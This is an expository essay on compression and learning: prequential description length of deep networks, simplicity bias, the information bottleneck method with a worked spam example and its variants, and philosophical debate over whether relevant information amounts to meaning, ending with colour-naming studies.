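Deep networks don't follow Occam's razor if simplicity means having few parameters. In the experiments of *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), the network that generalized best had around 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the data. But the number of weights sets only an upper limit on a network's description length. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, tested whether networks compress their training data when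 the description of the model is counted too. They used prequential coding, a method that never sends the weights.

A sender and a receiver have the same set of images, but only the sender has the labels. They agree on a network design, its starting weights and a training procedure.

1. The sender transmits the first few labels without a model, which takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits each when there are ten classes.
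2. Both sides train the same network on those labels.
3. The network gives probabilities for the next batch of labels, and the sender encodes each true label in −log₂ p bits.
4. Both sides retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process until no labels are left.

At the end, the receiver has all the labels and can reproduce the trained network. The total length is the sum of −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ) over all examples, where each probability comes from a network that hasn't yet been trained on that label. Blier and Ollivier compared this code with others on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The figures are in thousands of bits, and those in the middle two rows count only the weights.

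| How the sender transmits the labels | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Without a model | 199 | 166 |
| With the weights as 32-bit numbers | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| With weights shrunk by network compression | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Prequential coding | 4.1 | 45.3 |

The prequential code is 2 per cent of the no-model length for MNIST and 27 per cent for CIFAR-10, and the networks it uses classify 99.5 and 93.3 per cent of new images correctly. So a large network can be part of a very short description of its data. Networks can also memorize random labels, but Blier and Ollivier note that no code can compress such labels. When they tried to do so with another kind of code, the length was the same as with no model.

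Blier and Ollivier picked the designs and settings that gave the shortest codes, but choosing among a thousand options adds only ten bits to the code. Two other reservations are more serious. First, the code covers labels, not weights. The total must somehow contain the trained network, but Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that Blier and Ollivier left open how many of the bits belong to it. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses the same loss-curve estimate as Finzi and colleagues, who don't consider the estimate rigorous. Second, the network predicts every label before seeing it, so a short prequential code shows that the network generalizes well but can't explain why.

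### Why training finds simple functions

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, looked for the explanation in untrained networks. They used the problem of the seven switches, which has 128 inputs, each with a yes/no answer, and so 2^128 (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. They assigned random weights to a network with ten layers of 40 tanh units, recorded which function it computed, and repeated this 100 million times. To measure the complexity K of each function, they applied a method from file compression to its list of 128 answers.

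Functions chosen at random are nearly all complex, because the number of functions with complexity K grows like 2ᴷ. But the probability that a random, untrained network computes a given function of complexity K falls roughly like 2⁻ᴷ. The two effects cancel, so the network's function is about as likely to be simple as complex.

To test whether this bias matters, the researchers weakened it by drawing the starting weights from a wider range, which makes complex functions more common in networks with tanh units. They compared a standard deviation of 1 with one of 8. They trained each network on 64 of the inputs until it made no errors and tested it on the other 64, with 1,000 random starts for each target function. The networks with the weaker bias did much worse on simple targets, and both kinds did badly on very complex ones. A learner that picked at random among the functions that fit the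 training data did no better than chance.

With the weaker bias, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but that wasn't enough to offset the growth in the number of complex functions. The bias towards simplicity in these networks therefore has to have about the right strength.

Mingard and colleagues could predict the results without modelling training, which is evidence against the possibility that wider starting weights had harmed training in some other way. They multiplied the untrained network's probability for each level of complexity by (1 − ε)ᵐ, the chance that a function with error ε fits m examples, which is also the first step of the Occam bound. The prediction closely matched the functions that gradient descent found. Wider starting weights also made generalization worse on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but those problems are too big for the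 full calculation. The researchers say that they have addressed why large networks generalize at all. The features learned during training probably play a large part in why some networks generalize better than others, which is a separate question.

Wilson argues that none of this is peculiar to neural networks. He fits curves with a high-degree polynomial, f(x) = Σ wⱼxʲ, and adds to the loss a penalty Σ γʲwⱼ² with γ > 1, which penalizes the coefficients of higher powers of x more heavily. The model can still use those powers, but does so only when they improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. Wilson calls this a soft preference. In his tests on three kinds of curve, a 15th-degree polynomial with this penalty did at least as well as both a parabola and an unpenalized 15th-degree polynomial, for every amount of data. A 150th-degree version could fit pure noise perfectly and still produce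 a sensible curve for structured data.

Wilson suggests that large networks prefer simple solutions because so many weight settings produce them. He cites an experiment by Chiang and colleagues (2022), who drew weights at random until a network fit the training data. Those networks generalized about as well as trained ones. Wilson also reports that larger models can take less memory to store after training than smaller ones, and calls the reason an open question. His claim that old theory already accounts for generalization seems too strong to me, judging by the bounds alone. They guarantee an error rate of no more than 16.6 per cent, but the network that Blier and Ollivier trained on the same images was wrong less than 7 per cent of the time.

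### When the simple rule is the wrong one

A network that tells swans from bears by colour will misclassify a polar bear. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce experiments that controlled how simple each clue was. In one, every picture had a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the picture. The trained networks ignored the photographs completely. Shuffling only the photographs among the test pictures did not change the networks' accuracy, whereas shuffling only the digits reduced it to chance.

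The Occam bound still holds here, because "look at the digit" is a short rule that will keep working on pictures from the same source. The rule fails when the source changes, which the bound doesn't cover. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a very simple solution to a problem engineers have failed to solve for decades deserves suspicion, because it is probably a shortcut.

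Another of Shah and colleagues' experiments is harder to reconcile with the razor. They made the simple clue uninformative for a tenth of the examples, while each of the complex clues still gave the right answer every time. Using a complex clue required a boundary with four straight pieces, whereas the simple clue required a single straight line. The networks still relied on the simple clue alone. A sender using that clue would need one extra bit for each uninformative example, or 1,000 bits for every 10,000 examples, which is far more than it takes to describe three more pieces of boundary. The complex rule therefore gives a shorter total description, and the networks preferred simplicity more strongly than MDL would justify. The data were artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that, without a general definition of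 a feature, researchers can show such an extreme bias most easily in data whose features they have built themselves.

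## Keeping only the relevant information: the bottleneck defined

Description length counts every bit of the data, useful or not. Lossy compression can drop the useless part, but only once someone has chosen a measure of error. In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) proposed a way to derive that measure from data.

"The Information Bottleneck Method" uses speech as its main example. A recording of someone talking takes up far more bits than a transcript, so if only the words matter, a good code could throw away nearly all of the sound. To find such a code with rate-distortion theory, an engineer would need a formula for how bad it is to replace one sound wave with another. The obvious formula, the average squared difference between the waves, treats a change of pitch as a serious error even when the words stay the same. Nobody knows the right formula, which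 would depend on how the auditory system works and on the speech a listener heard early in life.

People do have recordings with transcripts, however. Tishby and colleagues therefore bring in a second variable, Y, and define the relevant part of X as whatever helps to predict Y. If Y is the transcript, the relevant part of the sound is what distinguishes one word from another. If Y is the speaker's name, the same recordings have a different relevant part. Someone still has to choose Y, but that is much easier than writing an error formula, because it takes only examples of X and Y together. (Whether relevance in this sense has anything to do with meaning is a separate question.)

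### The objective

A code here is a table of probabilities p(t|x), the chance that input x gets the codeword t. The code may use randomness, but it sees only X, so the three variables form the chain Y → X → T. The best code is the one that minimizes

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The first term is the number of bits T keeps about the input X, and I(T;Y) is the number of bits T supplies about the relevance variable Y. The aim is to keep the first small and the second large. The weight β is the number of extra bits about X that one would accept to gain one bit about Y. When β is 1 or less, no code does better than one that ignores its input. Such a code scores zero, and the objective can't fall below zero because, by the data processing inequality, T never holds more information about Y than about X.

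Statisticians have long called a summary T a sufficient statistic if it keeps all the relevant information, so that I(T;Y) = I(X;Y), and minimal if no coarser summary also does this. For someone estimating the bias of a coin from 100 tosses, the number of heads is a minimal sufficient statistic, because the order of the tosses adds nothing. As β grows without limit, the bottleneck's solution approaches a minimal sufficient statistic. Shamir, Sabato and Tishby, in *Learning and Generalization with the Information Bottleneck*, describe the objective as a trade-off between minimality and sufficiency. The trade-off is useful because an exactly sufficient code can merge two inputs only if they give the same probabilities for Y, and in real data hardly any two inputs do.

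The method also assumes that the joint distribution of X and Y is known. In practice, people estimate it by counting how often each pair occurs in a sample. Shamir and colleagues prove that, for a code fixed in advance, the sample size needed to estimate the two terms depends mainly on the number of codewords rather than the number of possible inputs. A code with few codewords can therefore be scored reliably even when the sample is much too small to estimate the full joint distribution.

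### Where the error measure comes from

The derivation is ordinary calculus:

1. Write both terms of the objective as sums involving p(t|x), and add the condition that the probabilities for each x sum to 1.
2. Differentiate with respect to each p(t|x). The quantities p(t) and p(y|t) are averages that depend on p(t|x), so they change as well, but the extra terms cancel.
3. Set the derivative to zero. This gives log₂(p(t|x)/p(t)) = β Σ p(y|x) log₂(p(y|t)/p(y)) + a term that depends only on x, where the sum runs over y.
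4. Subtract β Σ p(y|x) log₂(p(y|x)/p(y)) from the sum and add it to the last term. It doesn't involve t, so the last term still depends only on x. What remains of the sum is −β times a KL divergence.

Undoing the logarithm gives the first of three equations. The other two follow from the rules of probability:

p(t|x) = p(t) · 2^(−β D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t))) / Z(x,β)

p(t) = Σ p(x) p(t|x)

p(y|t) = Σ p(y|x) p(t|x) p(x) / p(t)

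Both sums run over x, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities for each x sum to 1. An input is likely to get codeword t if t is common and t's forecast of Y, p(y|t), is close to the input's forecast, p(y|x).

Rate-distortion theory has a solution of the same form, with the user's error measure in the exponent. Here KL divergence has taken that place, although nobody put it there. There is a simple reason for this. Anyone who knows only the codeword has to encode Y with the codeword's forecast in place of the input's own, and the average penalty in extra bits is exactly the relevant information that the code has lost:

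I(X;Y) − I(T;Y) = average of D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t)).

So the choice of mutual information as the measure of relevance already contains the choice of KL divergence as the measure of error.

### The algorithm

The three equations define one another in a circle. The encoder p(t|x) depends on the forecasts p(y|t), and the forecasts depend on the encoder. Tishby and colleagues turn the circle into a procedure:

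1. Choose β and the number of codewords, and fill the table p(t|x) with random probabilities.
2. Calculate how common each codeword is, p(t).
3. Calculate each codeword's forecast, p(y|t).
4. Calculate the KL divergence between every input's forecast and every codeword's forecast, and use the first equation to get a new table p(t|x).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the table stops changing.

Each step lowers the same quantity, I(X;T) plus β times the average KL divergence, or leaves it unchanged. That quantity differs from the objective only by a constant and can't fall below zero, so its value must settle, but it may settle above the lowest possible value. The quantity is convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minimum) in each of the three distributions when the other two stay fixed, but not in all three together, and Tishby and colleagues point out that their proof doesn't imply a unique solution.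 The resulting code can therefore depend on the random starting point.

A code that gives every input the same probabilities satisfies all three equations at every β, however poor it is. Agmon (2023) stresses in *The Information Bottleneck's Ordinary Differential Equation* that the equations are therefore necessary for the best code but not sufficient. A common precaution is to start at a low β and raise it slowly. At each stage the program makes two slightly different copies of every codeword, runs the algorithm and checks whether the copies drift apart. *Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2013), which extends the method to several variables, describes this as a heuristic with no guarantee of finding the best code.

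### An example with four inputs

Suppose a mail server receives four equally common kinds of message, and that spam makes up 95 per cent of kind A, 85 per cent of B, 15 per cent of C and 5 per cent of D. X is the kind of message, and Y is whether it is spam. Half of all messages are spam, so Y has an entropy of 1 bit.

A code that keeps all four kinds apart uses log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The uncertainty left about Y is 0.286 bits for A and D and 0.610 bits for B and C, or 0.448 on average, so the code supplies 0.552 bits about Y. A code that only distinguishes {A, B} from {C, D} uses 1 bit. Its forecasts are 90 and 10 per cent spam, which leave 0.469 bits of uncertainty, so it supplies 0.531 bits about Y. The second bit about X therefore adds only 0.021 bits about Y. This 0.021 bits, the loss from grouping, is the average of two KL divergences: 0.024 bits for forecasting 90 per cent when the true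 probability is 95 per cent, and 0.018 bits when it is 85 per cent.

When β is low, the best code has just one group, with a forecast of 50 per cent. To find where it splits, imagine two copies of the group whose forecasts differ very slightly, say 50.1 and 49.9 per cent. In one round of the algorithm, A and B shift a little towards the copy with the higher forecast, while C and D shift towards the other. This changes the forecasts, and the gap between them gets multiplied by

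β × (variance of the spam rates within the group) / (p(1 − p)),

where p is the group's forecast. The four rates differ from 0.5 by 0.45, 0.35, −0.35 and −0.45, so their variance is 0.1625, and dividing by 0.25 gives 0.65. The gap shrinks in each round if 0.65β is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The single group therefore splits at β = 1/0.65 ≈ 1.54.

The same calculation applies to the group {A, B}. Its spam rates are only 0.05 above and below their average of 0.9, so the variance is 0.0025, and p(1 − p) is 0.09. The gap between two copies of this group starts to grow at β = 0.09/0.0025 = 36.

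| β | Best code | I(X;T), bits | I(T;Y), bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1.54 | one group | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | two groups, partly random | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| 5 | two groups, almost fixed | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 100 | four groups, almost fixed | 1.97 | 0.55 |

At β = 2, the optimal code assigns messages partly at random, putting A in the mostly-spam group 96 per cent of the time and B 92 per cent of the time. It scores −0.12 on the objective, where lower is better, compared with −0.06 for the code that always puts A and B together. Occasionally assigning messages at random makes the codeword less informative about the kind of message, and at β = 2 this reduction outweighs the loss of relevant information.

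### The information curve and its phase transitions

Plotting I(T;Y) against I(X;T) for the best code at every β gives the information curve. No code lies above it. Its slope at each point is 1/β. In the example the slope at the origin is 0.65, so no code can supply more than 0.65 bits about spam per bit it keeps about the message. The data processing inequality limits the slope to 1, so Tishby and colleagues were wrong to write that such curves start with infinite slope. Farther from the origin, the curve flattens. Between β = 5 and about β = 35 the best code hardly changes, so the curve has something close to a corner at 1 bit. This suggests that the data fall naturally into two groups, a number nobody had to specify in advance.

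The points where the number of groups changes are the phase transitions. Tishby and colleagues compare them to second-order transitions in physics, in which a system changes its structure without a sudden jump. A heated magnet gradually loses its magnetism until none is left at a critical temperature. Similarly, the two groups in the example have almost identical forecasts just above β = 1.54, and the forecasts diverge as β rises.

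*The Dual Information Bottleneck* (2020) calls the critical points the skeleton of the information curve. The algorithm is also slowest at these points. For a yes/no Y, the number of rounds it needs near a critical point grows like 1/(1 − βλ), where λ corresponds to the 0.65 above. Raising β from 1.4 to 1.5 in the example makes the algorithm take about three and a half times as long.

Agmon works through a case with a known exact solution, a yes/no signal that comes through wrong 30 per cent of the time. The ratio of variances is 0.04/0.25 = 0.16, and the two groups do merge into one at β = 1/0.16 = 6.25. But nudging two copies apart doesn't reveal every transition. Agmon distinguishes groups that split from groups that appear with no members and then grow, and argues that the second kind is more common in practice. A test that only makes small changes to existing groups can't detect the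 second kind, because a group without members has no effect on either term of the objective, whatever its forecast.

The second transition in the spam example is of this kind. If we check every possible forecast for a new group, instead of only those close to 90 per cent, we find that adding a group with a forecast of about 92 per cent (or, by symmetry, 8 per cent) first improves the trade-off at β ≈ 34.7. The figure of 36 is where the two-group code becomes unstable, slightly after it has stopped being the best.

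### Gaussian variables

For most continuous data the three equations are too hard to solve. The exception is when X and Y are jointly Gaussian, meaning that they follow bell curves and have only linear relationships with each other. Chechik, Globerson and colleagues (2005), in *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables*, solved this case completely. The best code has the form

T = AX + ξ,

where A is a matrix that picks out certain directions in X and stretches or shrinks them, and ξ is random noise. Without the noise, T would carry infinitely many bits about X.

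Suppose first that X and Y are single numbers with correlation ρ. Below β = 1/ρ² the best code is pure noise. Above it, the signal gradually gets stronger relative to the noise. ρ² is the share of Y's variance that X explains, and the 0.65 in the spam example is the same quantity. The information curve is

I(T;Y) = −½ log₂(1 − ρ² + ρ² · 2^(−2 I(X;T))).

When X and Y have a correlation of 0.8, one bit about X supplies 0.47 bits about Y and two bits supply 0.66. Even infinitely many bits would supply only 0.74.

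When X has many dimensions, the relevant directions come in one at a time. Chechik and colleagues calculate them from the matrix Σ(x|y)Σ(x)⁻¹, which compares how much X varies when Y is known with how much it varies overall. Each of its eigenvectors is a direction in X, and the eigenvalue λ is the fraction of the variance in that direction that Y leaves unexplained. The direction enters the code at

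β = 1/(1 − λ).

Directions with correlations of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 would enter the code at β = 1.56, 4 and 25. Its number of dimensions jumps at each of these values, but the information curve stays smooth.

Canonical correlation analysis, a method Harold Hotelling published in 1935 for finding linear relationships between two sets of measurements, identifies these same directions. In this case the bottleneck gives an old technique a new justification. Users of the older method choose the number of directions with a significance test, whereas in the Gaussian bottleneck β fixes both the number of directions and the weight of each. Chechik and colleagues suggest that this would help small battery-powered sensors, which can send only a few bits and must use them for the right measurements.

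### A version with fixed groups

Anyone who wants to sort documents or customers into groups may find random assignment a nuisance. Strouse and Schwab, in *The Deterministic Information Bottleneck*, trace it to the first term of the objective. Since I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X), a code can lower its cost by being noisier, because noise raises H(T|X). They replace I(X;T) with the entropy of the codewords themselves and minimize

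H(T) − β I(T;Y).

I(X;T) is the right quantity to minimize when sending information through a channel, and H(T) is the right one when storing the result. The two can differ greatly. In tests at low β, the original method often spread every input evenly over all the codewords. Such a code has an I(X;T) of zero but the highest possible H(T), so it would use a lot of storage while recording nothing about the input.

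In the new version, each input x goes to whichever codeword has the highest value of

log p(t) − β D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t)).

The first term favours codewords that are already common, which keeps their number down. Strouse and Schwab reach this rule by gradually removing the reward for noise from the original problem. They say they haven't proved that the end point of this process solves the new problem, but they would be surprised if it didn't.

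On random artificial data, the new method scored about as well as the original on the original objective and much better on its own objective. It took 6 minutes on average, compared with 171 for the original. For the spam example, the best fixed code has one group up to β = 1/0.531 ≈ 1.88, two groups up to β = 1/0.0209 ≈ 47.9, and four after that. Both changes happen at higher β than in the original version, because a fixed code can't shift gradually to a finer grouping.

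### When the input determines the answer

In the spam example, knowing the kind of message still leaves some doubt about whether it is spam. In many classification problems, such as labelling photographs, each input in the data has exactly one label, so Y is a function of X. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) show in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* that the bottleneck behaves very differently in such cases.

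When the input determines the label, the information curve rises from the origin in a straight line with slope 1 until both quantities equal H(Y), then stays flat. Each β normally selects a point where the slope is 1/β, but this curve has only the slopes 1 and 0. Every β above 1 therefore selects the corner, where T is a copy of the label. At β = 1, all the points on the rising line are equally good. Varying β can't trace out the trade-off, because T goes straight from keeping nothing to keeping the whole label as β passes 1. The 1999 speech example comes close to this case. A clear recording nearly determines the words, so the method would return something very like the transcript over a wide range of β.

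Kolchinsky and colleagues fix this by squaring the first term and minimizing I(X;T)² − β I(T;Y). The penalty for each extra bit now rises with the number of bits already kept, so each β gives a single point even on a straight line. They tested both versions on the handwritten digits of MNIST, using a network that passed everything through a noisy layer of two units. With the original objective, they found only three kinds of solution: no compression, ten tight clusters (one per digit), and a single cluster. The change from ten clusters to one came at β ≈ 2.2 instead of the theoretical 1, probably because of the approximations in their method. With the squared version, they obtained ten, six, three and one clusters as they lowered β from 20 to 0.5.

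Even after this repair, a code can be optimal without being useful. Kolchinsky and colleagues show that every point on the rising line has a trivial solution, a code that reports the exact label some of the time and a fixed symbol the rest of the time. Any grouping of the labels also lies on the line. If photographs are labelled "border collie", "golden retriever" and "teapot", a code with too few bits for all the labels can merge the collies with the teapots and still be optimal, although merging the two dogs would be more sensible. In the MNIST experiment, one of the three-cluster solutions had a cluster for 1, another for 7 and a third for the other eight digits, and repeated runs grouped the digits differently.

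A and B were similar in the spam example because their forecasts overlapped, and KL divergence measures that overlap. When every input has a certain label, forecasts for different labels don't overlap at all. Merging two equally common classes then loses one bit of information about the label for each of their members, whichever classes they are, because all the information about which classes resemble each other was in the uncertainty of the labels.

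If a network with several hidden layers classifies every training example correctly, its last hidden layer must contain all H(Y) bits of information about the training labels. By the data processing inequality, every earlier layer must contain them too. Later layers can still contain less information about the input, but they lose none about the training labels. Tishby later suggested that successive layers lose some information about the label in exchange for more compression, but this can't happen on the training data of such a network.

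These results hold approximately even when the labels are slightly uncertain. If Y is within a small amount ε of being a function of X, the best codes for different β all lie within roughly −ε log ε of the corner, and different layers can trade at most about that much prediction for compression. The results also hold for a training set in which each input occurs only once, because each input then has only one label, even if people would disagree about it. They don't apply where the labels are noisy by design, as in the artificial task that Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used in 2017 to demonstrate the trade-off between layers.

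## Whether relevant information amounts to meaning

Shannon left meaning out of information theory, and the bottleneck was partly an attempt to bring it back in. Tishby and colleagues observed that many people considered statistical principles "almost irrelevant for the question of meaning". They replied that lossy compression gives a natural way to quantify relevant information, and they used "relevant" and "meaningful" as if the two words were interchangeable. They didn't spell out why, but the argument seems to be this:

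1. A signal means whatever it gives us information about.
2. A good code keeps the information about that thing and drops the rest.
3. The code therefore keeps the signal's meaning.

The first premise fits some uses of the word "means", as when we say that smoke means fire or that certain red spots mean measles. In 1957 the philosopher Paul Grice called this natural meaning and distinguished it from the kind that words have. One of his examples of the second kind was the bell on a bus, where three rings mean that the bus is full. The rings still mean this when the conductor is mistaken and the bus has room, whereas spots that don't come from measles don't mean measles. Information theory deals with correlations, so it handles natural meaning well, but it is less clear how much of the second kind it can capture.

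The second premise has a simpler defect, which is that I(T;Y) is only a number of bits. It measures how much we can learn about Y from a code, but not what we learn, so an optimal code can merge border collies with teapots. The theory contains a better candidate for the content of a codeword, its forecast p(y|t). In the spam example, the content of one codeword would be "90 per cent likely to be spam". With that change the second premise is reasonable, and the remaining objections concern the first.

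### Who chooses the relevance variable

Someone has to choose Y, so under the first premise the same recording has one "meaning" when Y is the transcript and another when Y is the speaker's name. Tishby and colleagues give a similar example for written text, where a grammar checker needs each word's part of speech and a search engine needs the dictionary sense that the writer of an ambiguous word intended. When Y is the dictionary sense, the code does keep something people would ordinarily call meaning, but only because people have already labelled the words with their senses.

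The meaning of a sentence is more stable than the information listeners get from it. If a caller with a blocked nose says that the shop is shut, the listener can learn that the caller has a cold, but the sentence is still about the shop, even for a listener who only wants to know about the cold. A defender could answer that meaning always depends on someone's interests, since a detective and a stenographer learn different things from the same phone call, but this example only shows that they get different information.

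### Meanings can be false

In 1981 Fred Dretske, a philosopher who built a theory of knowledge on Shannon's ideas, argued that a signal carries the information that something is true only if it is certain to be true given the signal. Information can't be false on this definition, and Dretske compared false information to decoy ducks, which aren't a kind of duck.

A theory of meaning has to allow for error, because people can think and say things that aren't true. Suppose that cows make someone think "cow", and that a horse on a dark night sometimes does too. The thought then carries at most the information that there is either a cow or a horse in bad light, not that there is a cow. If the thought means only what it carries information about, it was true even when a horse caused it, and every other mistake would also count as a true thought with a less specific meaning.

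The bottleneck doesn't require certainty, but it runs into the same difficulty. A genuine message in the mostly-spam group doesn't make the forecast for that group wrong, because a forecast of 90 per cent spam allows for one genuine message in ten. Since p(y|t) follows from the true joint distribution, it is always right about the group as a whole. Forecasts based on a poor sample can be wrong, but then whoever estimated the probabilities made the error.

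Dretske later responded by adding functions to his account. A fuel gauge that sticks at "full" misrepresents the tank because its function is to show the fuel level. In animals, such functions may come from natural selection. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, describe the standard example, a frog that snaps at small black spots. The habit evolved because such spots were usually flies, so on this account a spot means a fly, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made an error. Neither I(X;T) nor I(T;Y) reflects such a function, because both depend only on probabilities, and two codes with identical probabilities can exist for different reasons.

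### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised another objection in *Climbing Towards NLU* (2020), arguing that a system can't learn meaning from the form of language alone. The paper grew out of an online dispute that *To Dissect an Octopus* traces to 2018. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting replies. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. It handles small talk well, but when a bear attacks the islander and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus has no idea what bears or sticks are.

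In information-theoretic terms, the islands, the messages and the octopus form a chain. The octopus can't have more information about the islands than the messages contain, but they contain a good deal. If the first premise were right, the octopus's predictions would have meaning to the extent that they preserved this information. Bender and Koller deny that the predictions have meaning, because the octopus can't connect the words to anything outside the messages.

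Mutual information can't connect a label to what it stands for, because it stays the same when someone swaps the labels. "Left" and "right" are an extreme case. A reader who knew only text could learn that most people write with the right hand and that the heart lies slightly to the left. They could use both words perfectly and still not know which direction is which, because every sentence would fit a mirror-image world equally well.

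The bear itself is a weak part of the story. Language models now give sensible advice about bears, because plenty of people have written about them. The octopus fails in an emergency because it has read too little, which doesn't show that no amount of text would be enough. The harder question is whether its words would refer to anything, and there are at least three replies:

- Much of meaning may lie in the relations between concepts. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that language models could capture meaning in this sense, and that reference isn't essential to it.
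- Few subjects are as symmetrical as left and right. Perceived colours, for example, form an irregular shape, so a learner who knew how all the colour words relate to one another might find only one good way to match them to colours. This would still require access to colours at some point.
- People refer to things that they couldn't pick out. Hilary Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms, because he belonged to a community in which some people could. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen have suggested that the words of language models may refer in the same way.

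The third reply seems to me the strongest on reference, but it doesn't rescue the first premise. If it is right, the link between word and thing comes from a community's history, and measuring the model's information wouldn't reveal it. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) goes further than all three replies, suggesting that compression pushes models trained on any kind of input towards a structure that mirrors language. That would help explain how text and images could be matched, but the paper offers it as an interpretation. Many current models are also trained on images, so the octopus resembles fewer systems than it did in 2020.

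### Information that a system needs to survive

Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept that correlation alone isn't meaning, and look for a purpose that doesn't come from outside. If a scientist assigns a goal to a system, they argue, the resulting information has meaning for the scientist rather than for the system. Evolutionary functions don't satisfy them either, because those depend on the past and apply only to things that evolved. They settle on continued existence. Semantic information, in their definition, is the information about its surroundings that a system needs in order to maintain itself. To measure it, a researcher would proceed as follows:

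1. Choose a system, an environment and a time span, and measure the information that the system has about the environment at the start.
2. Measure the system's viability at the end. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the negative of the entropy of its state, because an organism has to stay within a small range of states to remain alive.
3. Scramble the correlations between system and environment, and see how far viability falls.
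4. Find the scrambling that destroys the most information without any loss of viability. The bits that are left are the semantic information, and the others are meaningless.

Swapping rocks between fields makes no difference to how many crumble within a year, so rocks have almost no semantic information. The same is true of hurricanes over an hour, provided they are moved to another warm ocean with cool air above. Birds that remember where they hid food have more semantic information, because they can't find their stores if they are moved to random places, and are then more likely to die.

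This is close to a bottleneck with survival in place of Y. For each amount of information kept, a curve gives the highest viability the system can reach. In this theory, information can also do harm, as in a mutant bacterium that senses where food is and swims away from it. The bacterium's information about the food is accurate, so this isn't quite the error Dretske was trying to explain.

The researcher still has to decide where the system ends, how long to wait and which starting probabilities to use, although Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing these to maximize the semantic information. More seriously, the definition excludes most of what people talk about. Knowing the shape of a distant galaxy hardly affects an astronomer's survival, so nearly all of that knowledge would count as meaningless. The theory explains why information matters to a bacterium much better than it explains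 what a sentence means.

### Colour words and the bottleneck limit

The bottleneck might explain why words divide the world where they do, even if it can't define meaning. Languages differ greatly in how they name colours, and some use a single word where English has several. In *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (2018), Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, including Tishby, tested whether these naming systems are efficient codes.

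Their main data came from the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialized societies named 330 coloured chips. They added similar data for English. The model is a game in which a speaker sees a colour and says a word, and a listener works out which colour the speaker probably saw. Its parts correspond to the bottleneck as follows:

- X is the speaker's idea of the colour. Since nobody perceives a colour exactly, the idea is a bell curve centred on one chip, in a three-dimensional space where distance roughly matches how different two colours look.
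- T is the word. The share of speakers who used each word for a chip gives the encoder p(t|x).
- Y is the colour itself.

I(X;T) then measures how complex the naming system is, and I(T;Y) measures how accurately it lets a listener identify colours. The researchers also needed to know how often people want to talk about each colour, which they estimated from the naming data. They averaged these estimates over languages and used the average for all of them. As a check, they repeated the analysis with all chips equally common.

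For each language, they found the β at which it came closest to the optimal code. They compared the results with an earlier model that measures complexity by the number of colour terms. Loss is the language's distance from the optimum, and mismatch is how much its naming pattern differs from that of the optimal code, with 0 for a perfect match.

| Need to name each colour | Model | Loss | Mismatch |
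|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated from naming data | Bottleneck | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Estimated from naming data | Number of terms | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Equal for all chips | Bottleneck | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Equal for all chips | Number of terms | 0.95 | 0.65 |

A small loss proves little on its own, because even a language with a single word for all colours would have no loss. Such a language is optimal at β = 1, and the languages in the study had an average β of only 1.03. Zaslavsky and colleagues therefore compared each language with 39 variants of itself, made by shifting all its categories around the colour circle. Of the real languages, 93 per cent did better than all their variants, and the rest did better than most of them. This comparison is the strongest evidence in the study, because the variants have the same number of words as the real language and equally neat categories.

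The bottleneck also predicts blurred boundaries between names. Speakers of the same language often disagree about what to call a chip, and the optimal codes have similar regions where no name dominates. The bottleneck's advantage over the earlier model comes from these patterns. When the researchers kept only the most common name for each chip, the two models matched the data about equally well (0.31 and 0.32).

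As β rises, the optimal code goes through phase transitions at which new colour categories appear, roughly in the order that Brent Berlin and Paul Kay proposed in 1969 for the growth of colour vocabularies. The exception is yellow, which appears first in the model, although the simplest vocabularies in the survey have words for black, white and red and no dominant yellow. Zaslavsky and colleagues suggest that these languages may be slightly suboptimal.

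### Criticism of the colour results

Estimating need from the same kind of data that the model then has to explain looks circular. Zaslavsky and colleagues tested the model on languages they had left out of the estimate, which helps, but the table shows that the mismatch doubles when all chips are equally common. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) report in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* that later work got equally good results using the frequency of colour words in English text. They add that researchers still assume that all cultures have the same needs, which is unlikely to be true.

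Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik also question the measure of complexity. If each colour has exactly one name, I(X;T) depends only on how often speakers use each word. For two words used equally often, it is 1 bit whether they divide the colours into warm and cool or into a random patchwork, although the patchwork would surely be harder to learn. Adding a synonym often leaves I(X;T) unchanged. The neatness of real categories has to come from the other term, since a listener would learn less about the colour from words that divide the colours into a patchwork.

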